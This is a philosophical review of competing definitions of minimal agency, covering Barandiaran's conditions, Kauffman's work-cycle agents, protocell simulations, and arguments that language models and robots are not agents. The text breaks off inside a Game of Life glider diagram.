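An individual and its environment inevitably affect each other, so a definition of agency needs a criterion for which of them is the source of an action. Stuart Kauffman and Alvaro Moreno, among others, offer one possible criterion by tying agency to the way a system gathers and channels energy to do work. By this standard, a cell acts when it pumps ions across its membrane but not when it drifts with the current.

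Barandiaran and colleagues reject energy use as a test of agency because of gliding birds. A bird can let the wind carry it and steer with only slight movements of its wings. Nearly all the energy comes from the air, yet gliding towards a target seems to be something the bird does. One could say the small wing movements cause the flight, but this would be a different kind of causation from supplying the energy.

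Another candidate is statistical influence. A researcher could record a system and its environment and check whether changes in one help to predict later changes in the other. If changes inside the system reliably came first, the system would count as the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues object that the usual measures assume stable statistics and only weakly non-linear interactions, which may rule out most cases of interest. They also think the measures would miss some clear actions. Suppose one person falls off a cliff and another dives from it into the ocean. Apart from a split second at the start, gravity, air friction and wind dominate both descents. The two records would look almost the same, and the researcher would need a large sample of nearly identical falls and dives to tell them apart.

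They therefore settle for a weaker notion than causation, which they call modulation, and express it in three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E)$$

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E)$$

$$\Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent and $E$ is the state of its environment. The first two equations give the rates at which these states change. Each rate depends on both states, so these equations don't distinguish the agent from the environment. $Q$ stands for the conditions and constraints under which the two interact, and $p$ for some of those conditions. The asymmetry comes from the third equation, in which $p$ changes depending on the agent's state, only during a limited interval $T$. No matching equation lets the environment change $p$.

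Before the dive, the diver is interacting with solid ground. A sequence of muscle movements, which is a change in $S$, carries the diver over the edge and removes the ground's support, which is a change in $p$. The first two equations then continue to apply under the new conditions, and gravity causes most of the descent. If somebody pushes the diver instead, the descent looks much the same, but the diver's state did not cause the change in $p$. The same muscle movements a few metres from the edge would produce only a jump forwards, so whether they amount to a dive also depends on the circumstances. Gliding fits this account too, since a slight movement of the wings changes how the wind carries the bird.

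Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent be able to modulate its coupling systematically and repeatedly. It doesn't have to do so all the time, and the environment may sometimes change $p$ by accident.

The equations do not fully distinguish diving from falling. Someone who absent-mindedly walks off a cliff also removes the ground's support through a sequence of muscle movements. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that a proper action is somehow aimed at an outcome, and that asymmetry does not capture this aim.

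They also admit that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a parameter, like $p$, or a variable, like $S$ and $E$. If a modeller wrote the diver's contact with the ground as another variable, the third equation could be absorbed into the first two, which would remove the asymmetry. They answer in part that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't be treated this way because no equation between the variables alone can express them. They still regard their account of modulation as incomplete and say that a more principled one would be "highly desirable".

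### Normativity and the first verdicts

The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but we don't usually call them actions. Barandiaran and colleagues say this is because no norm governs them. They add that the laws of nature alone cannot supply a norm, because a system must be able to fail to meet a norm, and a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A cell, however, can fail to recover its stability after a disturbance.

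Barandiaran and colleagues require the norm to come from the system's own organisation, not from a standard an observer invents, such as how many drinks a person's tremors spill. Living things have such norms because they are precarious, meaning that they would fall apart if they stopped maintaining themselves. Certain reactions have to happen at certain rates, and some surroundings sustain them better than others. Jonas called "to be" the intrinsic goal of metabolism. Even the simplest organism therefore has something to succeed or fail at, and Barandiaran and colleagues stress that they can say so without invoking "propositional beliefs".

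They apply the three conditions to five cases.

| Interaction | Is the system an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the norm come from the system? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No, the cell's organisation does not drive the process | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
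| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother drives the interaction | Yes, it keeps the kitten's temperature within viable limits | No |
| Bacterium swimming by metabolism-dependent chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In passive osmosis, a difference in concentration moves water across a cell's membrane without any work by the cell. The cell may benefit, as the kitten benefits from its mother's warmth, but neither does anything to bring the benefit about. No case fails on individuality alone, because Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as a precondition of the other two conditions. Asking whether something is the source of its actions, or has norms of its own, makes little sense unless it is an individual.

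These judgments apply to particular interactions rather than to whole creatures. The person with the tremors is presumably an agent when reaching for a cup, and a kitten that mews until its mother comes back may be one too. The full definition allows for this because it calls a system an agent "for a particular coupling".

The table tests each condition separately but does little to show that the three together are sufficient. In support of sufficiency, Barandiaran and colleagues say they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent. This will not persuade anyone who thinks an agent must also have beliefs, since they can cite the bacterium as a system that meets all three conditions but has no beliefs.

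### The full definition

Barandiaran and colleagues want a definition that describes what kind of organisation would produce the three properties. They call this a generative definition. In it, a system $S$ is an agent for a particular coupling $C$ with an environment $E$ if and only if it meets two main clauses, here in paraphrase:

1. $S$ is an open autonomous system in $E$.
   - $S$ is a network of processes. Each one depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the network.
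   - $E$ consists of the processes outside $S$ that can affect $S$ and that $S$ affects.
   - $S$ depends on certain conditions, which $S$ itself specifies and which depend in turn on $E$.
2. $S$ modulates $C$ adaptively.
   - To modulate $C$ is to alter the constraints that determine the coupling, in a way that depends on $S$.
   - The modulation is adaptive if it contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up $S$.

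Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, restates the three conditions, renaming interactional asymmetry "causal asymmetry", and illustrates them with a protocell, a simplified precursor of a living cell. It contains three substances that produce one another:

$$A \rightarrow B + W, \qquad B \rightarrow C + M, \qquad C + F \rightarrow 2A$$

$F$ is food from outside, $W$ is waste, and $M$ is a molecule that assembles into a membrane. In one round, the three reactions together turn one molecule of $A$ and one of food into two of $A$, one of waste and one of $M$. If the food stops, $C$ can no longer turn back into $A$, and the loop runs down.

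Each reaction in the protocell gets its raw material from another, so the reactions form a network of the required kind, and the membrane separates that network from its surroundings. The network also determines what is good or bad for it. $B$ has to produce $M$ fast enough to replace decaying membrane, and the membrane has to let food in slowly enough to prevent bursting but fast enough to keep the reactions going.

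A protocell that did only this would be an individual with norms, but not yet an agent, because the second clause requires it to regulate its coupling with its environment. It could do so by adjusting what its membrane lets in and out, or by propelling itself towards food. Barandiaran says that a cell has compelling "reasons" to swim towards higher concentrations of nutrients, because it needs to eat. He puts "reasons" in quotation marks, and says that protocells, bacteria and plants are "a long way from holding genuine intentions".

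He also explains why simpler systems don't qualify as agents. A rock or a crystal keeps its form without doing anything, so it has no need to maintain itself. A hurricane is closer to an organism because its circulation helps to sustain it while energy flows through it. But a tornado disappears when the weather changes, and "there is nothing it can do" to survive. Although it can damage its surroundings, it cannot regulate the conditions it depends on.

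The definition of the environment covers only what can affect the system. *E. coli* swims through three-dimensional space but has no access to that movement. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that from the bacterium's perspective there is only a concentration that rises and falls as its flagella turn.

These examples all come from biology or chemistry, but the definition does not require an agent to be alive. The processes in the network can be of many kinds, including patterns of brain activity and social habits, and a machine could be an agent if it had an organisation analogous to metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency when an organism's conditions require it to regulate its interactions. By inference, a dormant bacterial spore would probably not be an agent until it revives.

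Most machines do not, and Barandiaran and colleagues specifically exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a system that optimises "an externally fixed function". This rules out many systems that artificial life researchers have called agents, including robots whose only goal is a score their designers chose. The definition also excludes, again by inference, the thermostat and the Khepera robot from the earlier sections, because their parts do not decay when someone takes them apart and nothing they do helps to keep those parts in existence.

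The pond probe that runs on algae is a harder case. Its engine needs a charged battery, and the battery goes flat unless the engine takes the probe to algae. Driving and charging therefore depend on each other. On a literal reading, this makes them a small autonomous network, and the probe regulates its coupling with the pond in a way that keeps the network going.

Barandiaran might respond with what he says about robots, that they depend on humans for their design and continued existence and that external constraints fully determine them. But dependence on a designer cannot be decisive, because the protocells that researchers hope to synthesise would still maintain themselves. A better reply is that the probe's casing, sensor and counter do not depend on its activity, so only a small part of the probe maintains itself. The definition does not specify how large that part has to be.

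### Habits as candidate agents

If the network need not be metabolic, the self-maintaining individual could be something other than an organism's body. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that it could be a habit. A man who smokes whenever he drinks coffee strengthens the habit each time, and it may fade if he stops. Like a cell, the habit is precarious. It lasts by creating the conditions for its own repetition. It may also be bad for the organism that has it, so its norms can differ from those of biological survival.

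Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe human agents this way, as "a mesh of habits" that asserts its own identity through action. They use this to explain why people act for the sake of things like philosophy, which do little for their metabolism. They allow that someone who prefers to talk about representations could think of the mesh as a network of beliefs that maintains itself and grows. This would bring belief into the definition, but only as one of the things an agent could be made of.

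In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) applied the 2009 definition to habits in a computer model. In the model, a simple robot's sensors and motors interact with an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium", a controller that tends to repeat earlier patterns of sensing and movement and that changes as the robot repeats them. Egbert argues that certain structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that benefit their viability.

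The candidate agent in this study is a pattern of activity, which the robot's body helps sustain. A habit could therefore be an agent under the definition even though the robot that performs it is not. However, Egbert's argument is about a simulation, and a programmer wrote the rules that determine whether its patterns persist or fade. Someone who doubts that a simulated creature can have stakes of its own will also doubt that a simulated habit can.

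Egbert also compares these structures' adaptation with two forms of chemotaxis (movement in response to a chemical). In the metabolism-independent form, a bacterium responds to the chemical itself, whether or not it can use it. In the metabolism-based form, its response depends on how well its metabolism is working. The 2009 verdict on bacteria is specifically about the metabolism-based form, but the familiar mechanism in *E. coli*, where contact between an attractive chemical and the receptors suppresses tumbling, looks more like the metabolism-independent form.

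It is unclear whether a bacterium that swims by this mechanism is an agent. It seems to meet the second clause of the definition, because swimming towards sugar helps to maintain the cell. But Barandiaran and colleagues add in a note that the system as a whole must do the regulating, and that a subsystem following a fixed norm of its own acts as an external constraint on the agent. By that standard, a receptor pathway that works the same way whatever the cell needs would be an external constraint, like a built-in thermostat. They list the status of adaptive reflexes among their unsolved problems, so the definition is least clear for a case that many researchers treat as the standard example of minimal agency.

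### Measuring control over a boundary

The 2009 definition gives no procedure for calculating whether a system is an agent. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia propose one in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*. They also object to identifying the individual first and then asking how it modulates its coupling with the environment, because in living systems individuation and modulation seem to happen together. They suggest defining an agent as a system that can extend its own causal boundary to include parts of the environment, and contract it again.

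Aguilera and colleagues locate an agent's boundary using $\Phi$, a quantity from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. Roughly, $\Phi$ measures how much more the parts of a system jointly constrain its past and future states than they would if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. Aguilera and colleagues calculate $\Phi$ for different groups of parts and draw the boundary around the group with the highest value.

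Their first model has three units, each in one of two states at every time step. A sensor $S$ influences a motor $M$, the motor influences the environment $E$, and the environment influences the sensor. The motor also directly influences the sensor, and the experimenters vary the strength of this connection. When it is strong, the sensor and motor together have the highest $\Phi$, but they are "practically 'blind'" to the environment because the sensor mostly responds to the motor. When it is weak, all three units together have the highest $\Phi$, and no separate agent stands out. At a strength of about 1.1, the boundary switches between enclosing the sensor and motor and enclosing all three units as their states change.

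Aguilera and colleagues take this movement as a sign that an agent is opening and closing its connection with the environment. They let $\Delta\Phi$ be the value for the sensor and motor minus the value for all three units, and define their measure of agency as

$$A = \langle|\Delta\Phi|\rangle - |\langle\Delta\Phi\rangle|,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. If $\Delta\Phi$ is always 0.1, both terms equal 0.1 and $A$ is zero. If it alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the first term is still 0.1 but the second is zero, so $A$ is 0.1. The measure is above zero only when the boundary moves.

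They then evolved agents with the same structure to do a task. The world had two squares, one lit and one dark, and at each step there was a 1 in 32 chance that the light would switch. The agent could sense whether its square was lit and had to spend as much time as possible in the light. A genetic algorithm bred a population of 100 agents over 5,000 generations for each of 36 connection strengths between agent and environment. Aguilera and colleagues then calculated $A$ for the 20 best agents at each strength.

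Most of these agents had an $A$ of zero, so an agent could do as well as the setting allowed without any agency by this measure. Around a strength of 1, however, most of the best agents scored above zero. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that at this strength the task is possible but not trivial, because the agent has to combine information over time to filter out noise. At higher strengths a simple reaction to the input is enough, and only some of the agents had a high $A$.

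This result is suggestive, but the measure combines only individuality and interactional asymmetry, leaving out the norms in the definition that inspired it. The agents in the task evolved to maximise a score that the experimenters chose, and no unit runs down if the agent stays in the dark. Because they optimise an externally fixed function, they are not agents under the 2009 definition, whatever their value of $A$. A moving boundary also doesn't show whether the agent or the environment moved it, because $\Phi$ depends on the state of the environment as well as on the states of the sensor and motor.

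### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel and colleagues use the 2009 definition to argue that agency is relative to the observer's choices. They divide its requirements into individuality, being the source of action, having a goal and adapting to pursue that goal. They argue that judging each requirement depends on an arbitrary prior commitment. These four commitments form a frame of reference, and a system can be an agent in one frame but not in another.

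For individuality, they give the example of a learning program that processes its observations through a neural network. One could draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The choice affects important quantities, including which policy is optimal. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the agents one discovers in a causal model depend on which variables it includes.

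Their argument about goals draws on inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every behaviour is optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything a system does. Researchers therefore need some further principle to choose a more informative goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Whether a system adapts likewise depends on which changes in its behaviour count, as with the mouse that learned where the cheese was.

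The 2009 paper and Barandiaran's 2025 restatement contain material for a reply to this argument, though neither was written as one. The argument about goals concerns what an observer can infer from inputs and outputs, and Barandiaran and colleagues already say that judgements based on behaviour alone are much weaker than those based on a system's inner organisation. They would look for norms in what keeps the system going. A bacterium without food stops functioning whatever reward an observer assigns to it, but nothing comparable happens to a rock that fails to roll downhill. On individuality, they could say that a person's stick is not part of the person because the stick does not run down when the person puts it away.

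Barandiaran also argues that people who regard agency as a convenient shorthand for complicated physics would still have to explain why the shorthand is convenient for some systems and not for others. His own explanation is that some systems have an organisation that selects among the movements of their parts, much as a sieve selects among particles of flour. Knowing the size of a sieve's holes helps far more in predicting what will pass through than knowing the position of every particle.

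These replies are most convincing about goals. On asymmetry, Barandiaran and colleagues make a large concession: the modeller often chooses what counts as a parameter and what counts as a variable. They also leave open whether an agent could include tools or features of the environment that depend on it. Even the test of whether a process runs down requires a timescale, because rocks also erode.

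But needing to choose a timescale does not make the answer arbitrary. Whether a glacier is moving also depends on the timescale, and once that is chosen, the answer depends on the ice. Abel and colleagues would need to show that equally reasonable frames disagree about central cases such as the bacterium, and that no principle favours one frame over the others. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They also call the choice between frames an open problem, and self-maintenance could be one principle for choosing.

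### Large language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to large language models. They acknowledge that it is hard to deny these systems are agents on a computational view of the mind, where thinking is drawing inferences from representations. They find that view too liberal because it counts any suitable output as an action. They say an action needs a purpose, which is why reaching for a bicycle is an action and being blown towards it by the wind is not.

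They conclude that language models fail the individuality condition because people build and maintain them. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text as the model processes it, the mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. None of these produces or repairs itself by generating text.

Language models also fail the normativity condition. Training adjusts them to reduce an error that their developers defined, and nothing they do puts their own existence at risk. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that training on human writing gives the output a purposeful structure, but they think the purposes belong to the people who wrote the text. As further evidence, they say a model does not realise it has made a mistake unless prompted, although it can often find the mistake when asked.

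This evidence is weaker than the rest of their case, because they describe newer "reasoning" models with built-in planning and evaluation of their own output. However, a model that caught every error unprompted would still not meet their condition, because nothing would happen to it if it left the errors uncorrected.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less definite about interactional asymmetry. A model by itself is reactive, producing text only when prompted. But each piece of text it generates becomes part of its next input, and developers have added external memory, planning and software tools. They compare such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. Barandiaran and Almendros think these additions shift the asymmetry towards the model, so it fails this condition only partially.

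"Transforming Agency" calls language models "interlocutor automata" instead of agents. An automaton in this sense can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision but cannot define its own identity or norms.

Their verdict might change if the model depended differently on what keeps it running, but not if it only performed better. Suppose a language model with software tools had to earn the money to rent the computers it runs on, and stopped running if it failed. Running and earning would then depend on each other, as driving and charging do in the pond probe. The file containing the model would remain unchanged on disk after the money ran out, so at most the running process would be precarious. Whether that process could be an agent would again depend on how much of a system has to maintain itself.

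## Agents as metabolising systems that do work

Barandiaran and colleagues allow the self-maintaining network in an agent to be made of almost anything, even habits. Other researchers are stricter and require a physical system that takes in energy, does work with it, and uses some of that work to build its own body.

### Kauffman's autonomous agent

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, started from a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient. People say it is going to get food, which implies that it acts on its own behalf, yet it is only a physical system. In *Investigations* (2000), Kauffman asks what a physical system must be like to do so. His answer, restated in *Molecular autonomous agents* (2003), is that an autonomous agent is a system that can reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

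In a work cycle, a system does work and then returns to its starting state, so it can do the work again. Kauffman illustrates this with the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine made of a gas-filled cylinder and a piston. He adds a handle for moving the cylinder. The gas starts hot and compressed. It expands and pushes the piston while the cylinder touches a hot reservoir, which keeps the gas hot. Kauffman then pulls the cylinder away, and the gas cools as it continues to expand. Next he moves the cylinder against a cold reservoir and pushes the piston back in. Finally he moves the cylinder away again and keeps pushing until the gas is as hot as it was at the start.

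The gas expands spontaneously but has to be compressed by something else, so the cycle links a spontaneous process to a driven one. The cylinder also has to move at the right moments. Kauffman moves it by hand in the example, and gears move it in a real engine.

His hypothetical molecular agent does the same with chemicals. Its main part is a hexamer, a single strand of DNA six units long, with the sequence CCGCGG. The hexamer can hold two shorter strands, CCG and CGG, side by side and help them bond into a new strand. Since C pairs with G and paired strands run in opposite directions, the new strand has the same sequence as the old one. In 1986, Günter von Kiedrowski made a DNA hexamer that copies itself this way.

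Without help, the copying would go no further than equilibrium, where hexamers break apart as fast as they form. Kauffman therefore adds a chemical motor. It runs on pyrophosphate ($PP$), which releases energy when it splits into two phosphates ($P$):

$$\text{CCG} + \text{CGG} + PP \rightarrow \text{CCGCGG} + 2P$$

$$2P + \text{light} \rightarrow PP$$

One round goes as follows.

1. Pyrophosphate splits, and the energy it releases drives the short strands to form more hexamers than there would be at equilibrium.
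2. The phosphate that builds up makes the hexamer a better catalyst, so the reaction speeds up and uses up pyrophosphate.
3. Pyrophosphate inhibits the catalyst that rebuilds it, a job Kauffman gives to one of the short strands. As the pyrophosphate runs low, this catalyst starts to work.
4. Light excites an electron, and the energy the electron gives up as it falls back joins the phosphates into pyrophosphate again.

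Splitting pyrophosphate corresponds to Kauffman's push on the piston, and the two feedbacks to the gears. Kauffman reports that he and his colleagues wrote equations for this system and that it behaves as described. By 2003, chemists had made self-copying molecules and molecular motors, but nobody had combined them in one system.

A gas in a sealed box can do no work, however hot it is. If a membrane divides the box and the pressure is higher on one side, the gas does work by pushing the membrane. Kauffman takes from the chemist Peter Atkins the idea that work is a constrained release of energy. In an engine, the cylinder and piston are the constraints, because they turn the random motion of the gas into motion in one direction. But building the cylinder also took work. Kauffman concludes that work typically depends on constraints that themselves took work to build. A cell builds its own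 constraints. It spends energy making enzymes and a membrane, which channel further energy into building more of the cell, until there are two cells.

The definition requires an agent both to reproduce and to do work, so it excludes things that do only one. According to NMSR (2002), a New Mexico science group's report on a talk by Kauffman, he said that a crystal is not an autonomous agent because it reproduces without doing work, and that DNA is not one either. A car engine is excluded because it performs work cycles but does not reproduce.

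The definition is less convincing as an account of why anything matters to an agent. Kauffman acknowledges Hume's point that one cannot deduce an "ought" from an "is", and says that his definition "jumps this gap definitionally". He simply stipulates that a system of this kind acts on its own behalf. He suspects he has found the minimum physical conditions under which it becomes natural to talk of doing, acting and value. He may be right, but a critic could accept that people find such talk natural under those conditions without agreeing that the hexamer has anything at stake.

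### Pumping ions through a membrane

Kauffman's hexamers also have no boundary that would separate one agent from the next, or from the solution, in a flask. His later list of conditions includes one.

Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno had centred their account of agency on the boundary. *On the way towards 'basic autonomous agents'* (Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli, 2008) sums up this account by defining an agent as "a system that actively modifies its boundary conditions in a functional way". Boundary conditions here are the variables that define a system's relationship with its environment, such as the concentration difference across a membrane or the rate at which substances cross it. A modification is functional if it helps the system maintain itself, and active if the system has to do work to bring it about because it would not happen spontaneously.

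Swimming towards food meets these conditions, but so does the much simpler action of a proton pump, a protein in a cell's membrane that moves protons (hydrogen ions) from where they are scarce to where they are plentiful. Protons would otherwise drift the other way, so the cell has to use energy to run the pump. Pumping can benefit the cell by controlling the ions inside, which helps to prevent water from rushing in and bursting it. The difference in concentration also stores energy that the cell can use elsewhere. In *E. coli*, for example, protons flowing back into the cell turn the flagella. The requirement of work excludes passive osmosis, as the 2009 definition did.

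Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli insist on a membrane for two reasons. Without one, there is no practical way in chemistry to distinguish the system, which acts and benefits, from the surroundings it acts on. The system also has to make the membrane itself, because otherwise it could not control what gets through by changing the membrane's composition.

They do not think an agent needs genes. Their main assumption is that cells made of lipids (fatty molecules) and peptides (short chains of amino acids) became agents before any molecules served as templates for copying. Agency would then be older than reliable heredity. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2010) similarly separate agency from heredity when they define life as basic autonomy together with open-ended evolution.

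### The protocell simulation

Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli simulated such cells to test whether making peptides would help a cell survive. Each simulated cell has a membrane around a watery core. It takes in a nutrient, which a cycle of reactions turns into lipids for the membrane, amino acids and waste. The amino acids link up at random, and chains of 20 can lodge in the membrane. Water immediately flows in or out to keep the total concentration equal on both sides, so a cell that accumulates waste swells.

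Whether a cell survives depends on the ratio

$$\Phi = \frac{\text{area of the membrane}}{\text{area of a sphere with the same volume as the core}}.$$

At $\Phi = 1$ the cell is a taut sphere, and with any less membrane it would burst. Two equal spheres with the same combined volume have $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26, times the surface area, so when $\Phi$ reaches that value there is enough membrane for two cells and the cell divides. Real membranes stretch and bend a little, so the simulation used a wider range of $\Phi$, from 0.9 to about 1.39.

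In the first set of runs, the peptides only took up room in the membrane, and survival depended on how easily waste could leak out. Cells swelled and burst when the membrane's permeability to waste was below about 40 in the simulation's units. In a run at 200, the original cell divided seven times. In the second set, the peptides also changed the membrane's elasticity. Stretchier cells could survive with less leaky membranes than cells in the first set, while stiffer cells needed leakier ones.

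The third set bears most directly on agency. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli made the membrane almost impermeable to waste but let the peptides form channels through it. Cells avoided bursting if they made the peptides quickly and their channels carried waste well enough. Fast growth alone was no advantage, because a cell also had to stay stable. The products of a cell's own chemistry therefore changed its boundary in a way that kept the cell going.

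This is functional, but Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli doubt that it is action "in a proper sense". Waste leaves through the channels because it is more concentrated inside, so the cell never moves anything in a direction it would not go by itself. They think a pump would be a clearer case and leave it to future models. By their standard, the simulation shows something that may have preceded agency.

The distinction between channels and pumps also helps answer the gliding bird example, which Barandiaran and colleagues used to argue against energy as a test of agency. A definition that requires work only to change the boundary conditions can count gliding as action, because the bird does a little work whenever it adjusts its wings. It could also count a cell that spends energy to open a channel and then lets ions flow through unaided. The simulated channels don't meet this definition because they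 stay open whatever the cell does. One could object that the cell did work to build them, and it is not obvious why building a channel should count for less than opening one.

### Why a robot's actions are not enough

A robot does work in the required sense whenever it drives uphill, but Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, give a reason for denying that this makes it an agent. They argue that in the simplest organisms, building oneself and acting on the environment are two aspects of a single organisation, and only the observer separates them. A bacterium's sensing and swimming are metabolic, since they depend on the same kinds of material transformation as the processes inside the cell, and the cell builds the flagella it swims with.

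On this account, a robot lacks agency because its movements neither build nor maintain its body. A Khepera robot that reaches a lamp, for example, has not made or repaired any part of itself by getting there.

Moreno and Etxeberria describe how some lineages that relied on movement grew larger and developed a specialised system for sensing and moving, which in familiar animals is the nervous system. Its activity is decoupled from metabolism in the sense that a signal to move a leg does not itself build tissue. A robot's controller is also decoupled from its hardware, but metabolism still builds the animal's nervous system, and the animal's movements bring in the food that metabolism needs. So the argument against robots has to be that an agent's actions must together sustain the body that performs them, not that each action must be metabolic.

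### Jaeger on algorithmic mimicry

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) extends this kind of argument to everything that runs on a present-day computer. He holds that algorithms can imitate agency but cannot have it, and that "AI agent" is a misnomer.

Like Barandiaran and colleagues, he traces an organism's goals to its need to keep producing itself to continue existing. An algorithm spends no energy on persisting. Somebody can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works, and its objectives come, however indirectly, from the people who built it.

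Jaeger also argues that organisms are embodied in a way that computers are not. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware, but in a cell the two are inseparable. Genes specify the enzymes, and the cell needs enzymes to read the genes. The enzymes must also fold into the right shape, which no gene specifies and which depends on conditions the whole cell maintains. Putting an algorithm in a robot does not give it this kind of embodiment, in his view, because people still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the software.

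His remaining argument is that algorithms operate in a "small world", where someone has already defined every variable and possible problem, while organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and they must work out what is relevant. But a bacterium does not work this out afresh either, because evolution has settled which chemicals its receptors detect. A robot's sensors also pick up only a little of what is in the room. The difference seems to be that the bacterium builds its own receptors and needs them to survive, which brings the argument back to self-manufacture.

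Jaeger also says that algorithms cannot cope with ambiguous or ill-defined problems and that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely within the current framework. These claims about ability need evidence beyond his argument about agency. A program with nothing at stake would not be an agent in his sense, but it could still handle an ambiguous request very well.

Soto concludes that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they appear to have reflects the humans who made them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because those systems work within pre-programmed objectives, but they do not rule it out for future systems.

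### Mules and self-repairing robots

Taken literally, Kauffman's definition excludes neutered cats and almost all mules because they can't reproduce, even though a mule can do work such as pulling a cart. The mule's cells do divide and perform work cycles, so the definition seems to count the cells as agents but not the animal. Kauffman acknowledges exceptions in Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, where he says that all free-living cells fit his definition "excepting weird special cases", and adds that definitions are useful or useless rather than true or false.

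He could say that an agent need only belong to a kind that reproduces, but mules are hybrids and do not form such a kind. It would be simpler to drop the reproduction requirement, since its main use is to exclude things like car engines, and a self-maintenance requirement excludes those too. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno's account counts a mule as an agent because it eats, repairs its tissues and pumps ions through its membranes, whether or not it can have offspring. Heredity matters for whether a population of mules can evolve, not for whether one mule acts.

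Robots that gather their own energy are a more serious test. Engineers often call a robot autonomous if it can run without an external power supply. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system does, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it comes to exist as a system. Foraging for energy gives a robot only behavioural autonomy. Kauffman describes a small windmill with a vane that turns it to face the wind. The windmill detects a source of energy, responds appropriately and extracts work, but it neither reproduces nor maintains itself.

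The pond probe that runs on algae keeps itself running, but it fails Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli's requirement that the boundary belong to the system, because it did not make its casing and cannot alter it.

Suppose the probe could also replace a cracked casing or a worn propeller. If it took the parts from a store people kept stocked, most of the work of making the probe would still happen in a factory. If it moulded them from material in the pond, the verdict would be much harder to defend. Organisms do not make everything they need either. Humans must get vitamins from food, and the simulated protocells depend on an energy-rich nutrient they cannot make. Like the 2009 definition, these accounts leave open how much of itself an agent must produce. A machine that made all its own parts and assembled copies of itself would satisfy even Kauffman, who suggests in Metanexus' *Investigations* that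 his reaction networks might lead to "self-reproducing chemical robots".

Agents sometimes act against their own maintenance, which poses the opposite problem. A hunger striker deliberately refuses food, often suffering greatly, and the refusal does nothing to maintain the striker's body. Eubelen (2019) uses four real-life cases to argue that autonomy differs from self-maintenance and can even violate it. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring and relatives, and treats human suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort. This is plausible as biology but does not help with the definition, because an act that takes such effort looks more like agency than most, and a definition that requires every action to be functional would exclude it. The definition could instead require that an agent generally maintain itself, while allowing some actions that do not contribute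 to its maintenance.

### Organisation or chemistry

Most defenders of these definitions deny that the definitions favour carbon. Jaeger writes that the difference between living and non-living matter is "one of organization rather than composition", since organisms contain the same elements as everything else. Kauffman expected people to construct autonomous agents within decades. For Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli, a synthetic cell that built its own membrane and pumped ions through it would be an agent, even if every molecule in it came from a laboratory.

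Moreno and Etxeberria leave open whether people could build an organisation like that of organisms and whether agency could rest on different organising principles. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno later considers the simplest possible agent, natural or synthetic, and argues that anyone who wants to build one will still have to study how biology produced one. This advice about method does not imply that only biology could produce an agent.

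Jaeger argues that to be an agent, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. It would have to do this on a computer that did not separate hardware from software, using materials far more adaptable than any now available. He thinks such a system is more likely to come from a biological laboratory than from AI research.

If organisation is what matters, however, it may not have to be organisation of matter. Jaeger accepts that researchers have produced self-producing dynamics inside cellular automata, and that other formal systems can capture how a cell's processes depend on one another. But he argues that any such simulation must be incomplete, relying on mathematical arguments by the biologist Robert Rosen and others. The definitions based on work support a simpler reply. A real cell has to spend energy to keep its membrane intact, whereas a simulated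 membrane is maintained by the program's rules, and the computer draws power from the mains whether or not the simulated cell survives.

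## Agents as patterns inside a cellular automaton

Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli's simulated protocells have membranes because the programmers wrote equations for membranes. In a cellular automaton, the programmer supplies only a grid of cells, their starting states and one rule that updates every cell. Any agent on the grid has to be a pattern in the cells' states, with no ready-made boundary.

The diagram shows a glider in the Game of Life going through its cycle, with # marking a live cell. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

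```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
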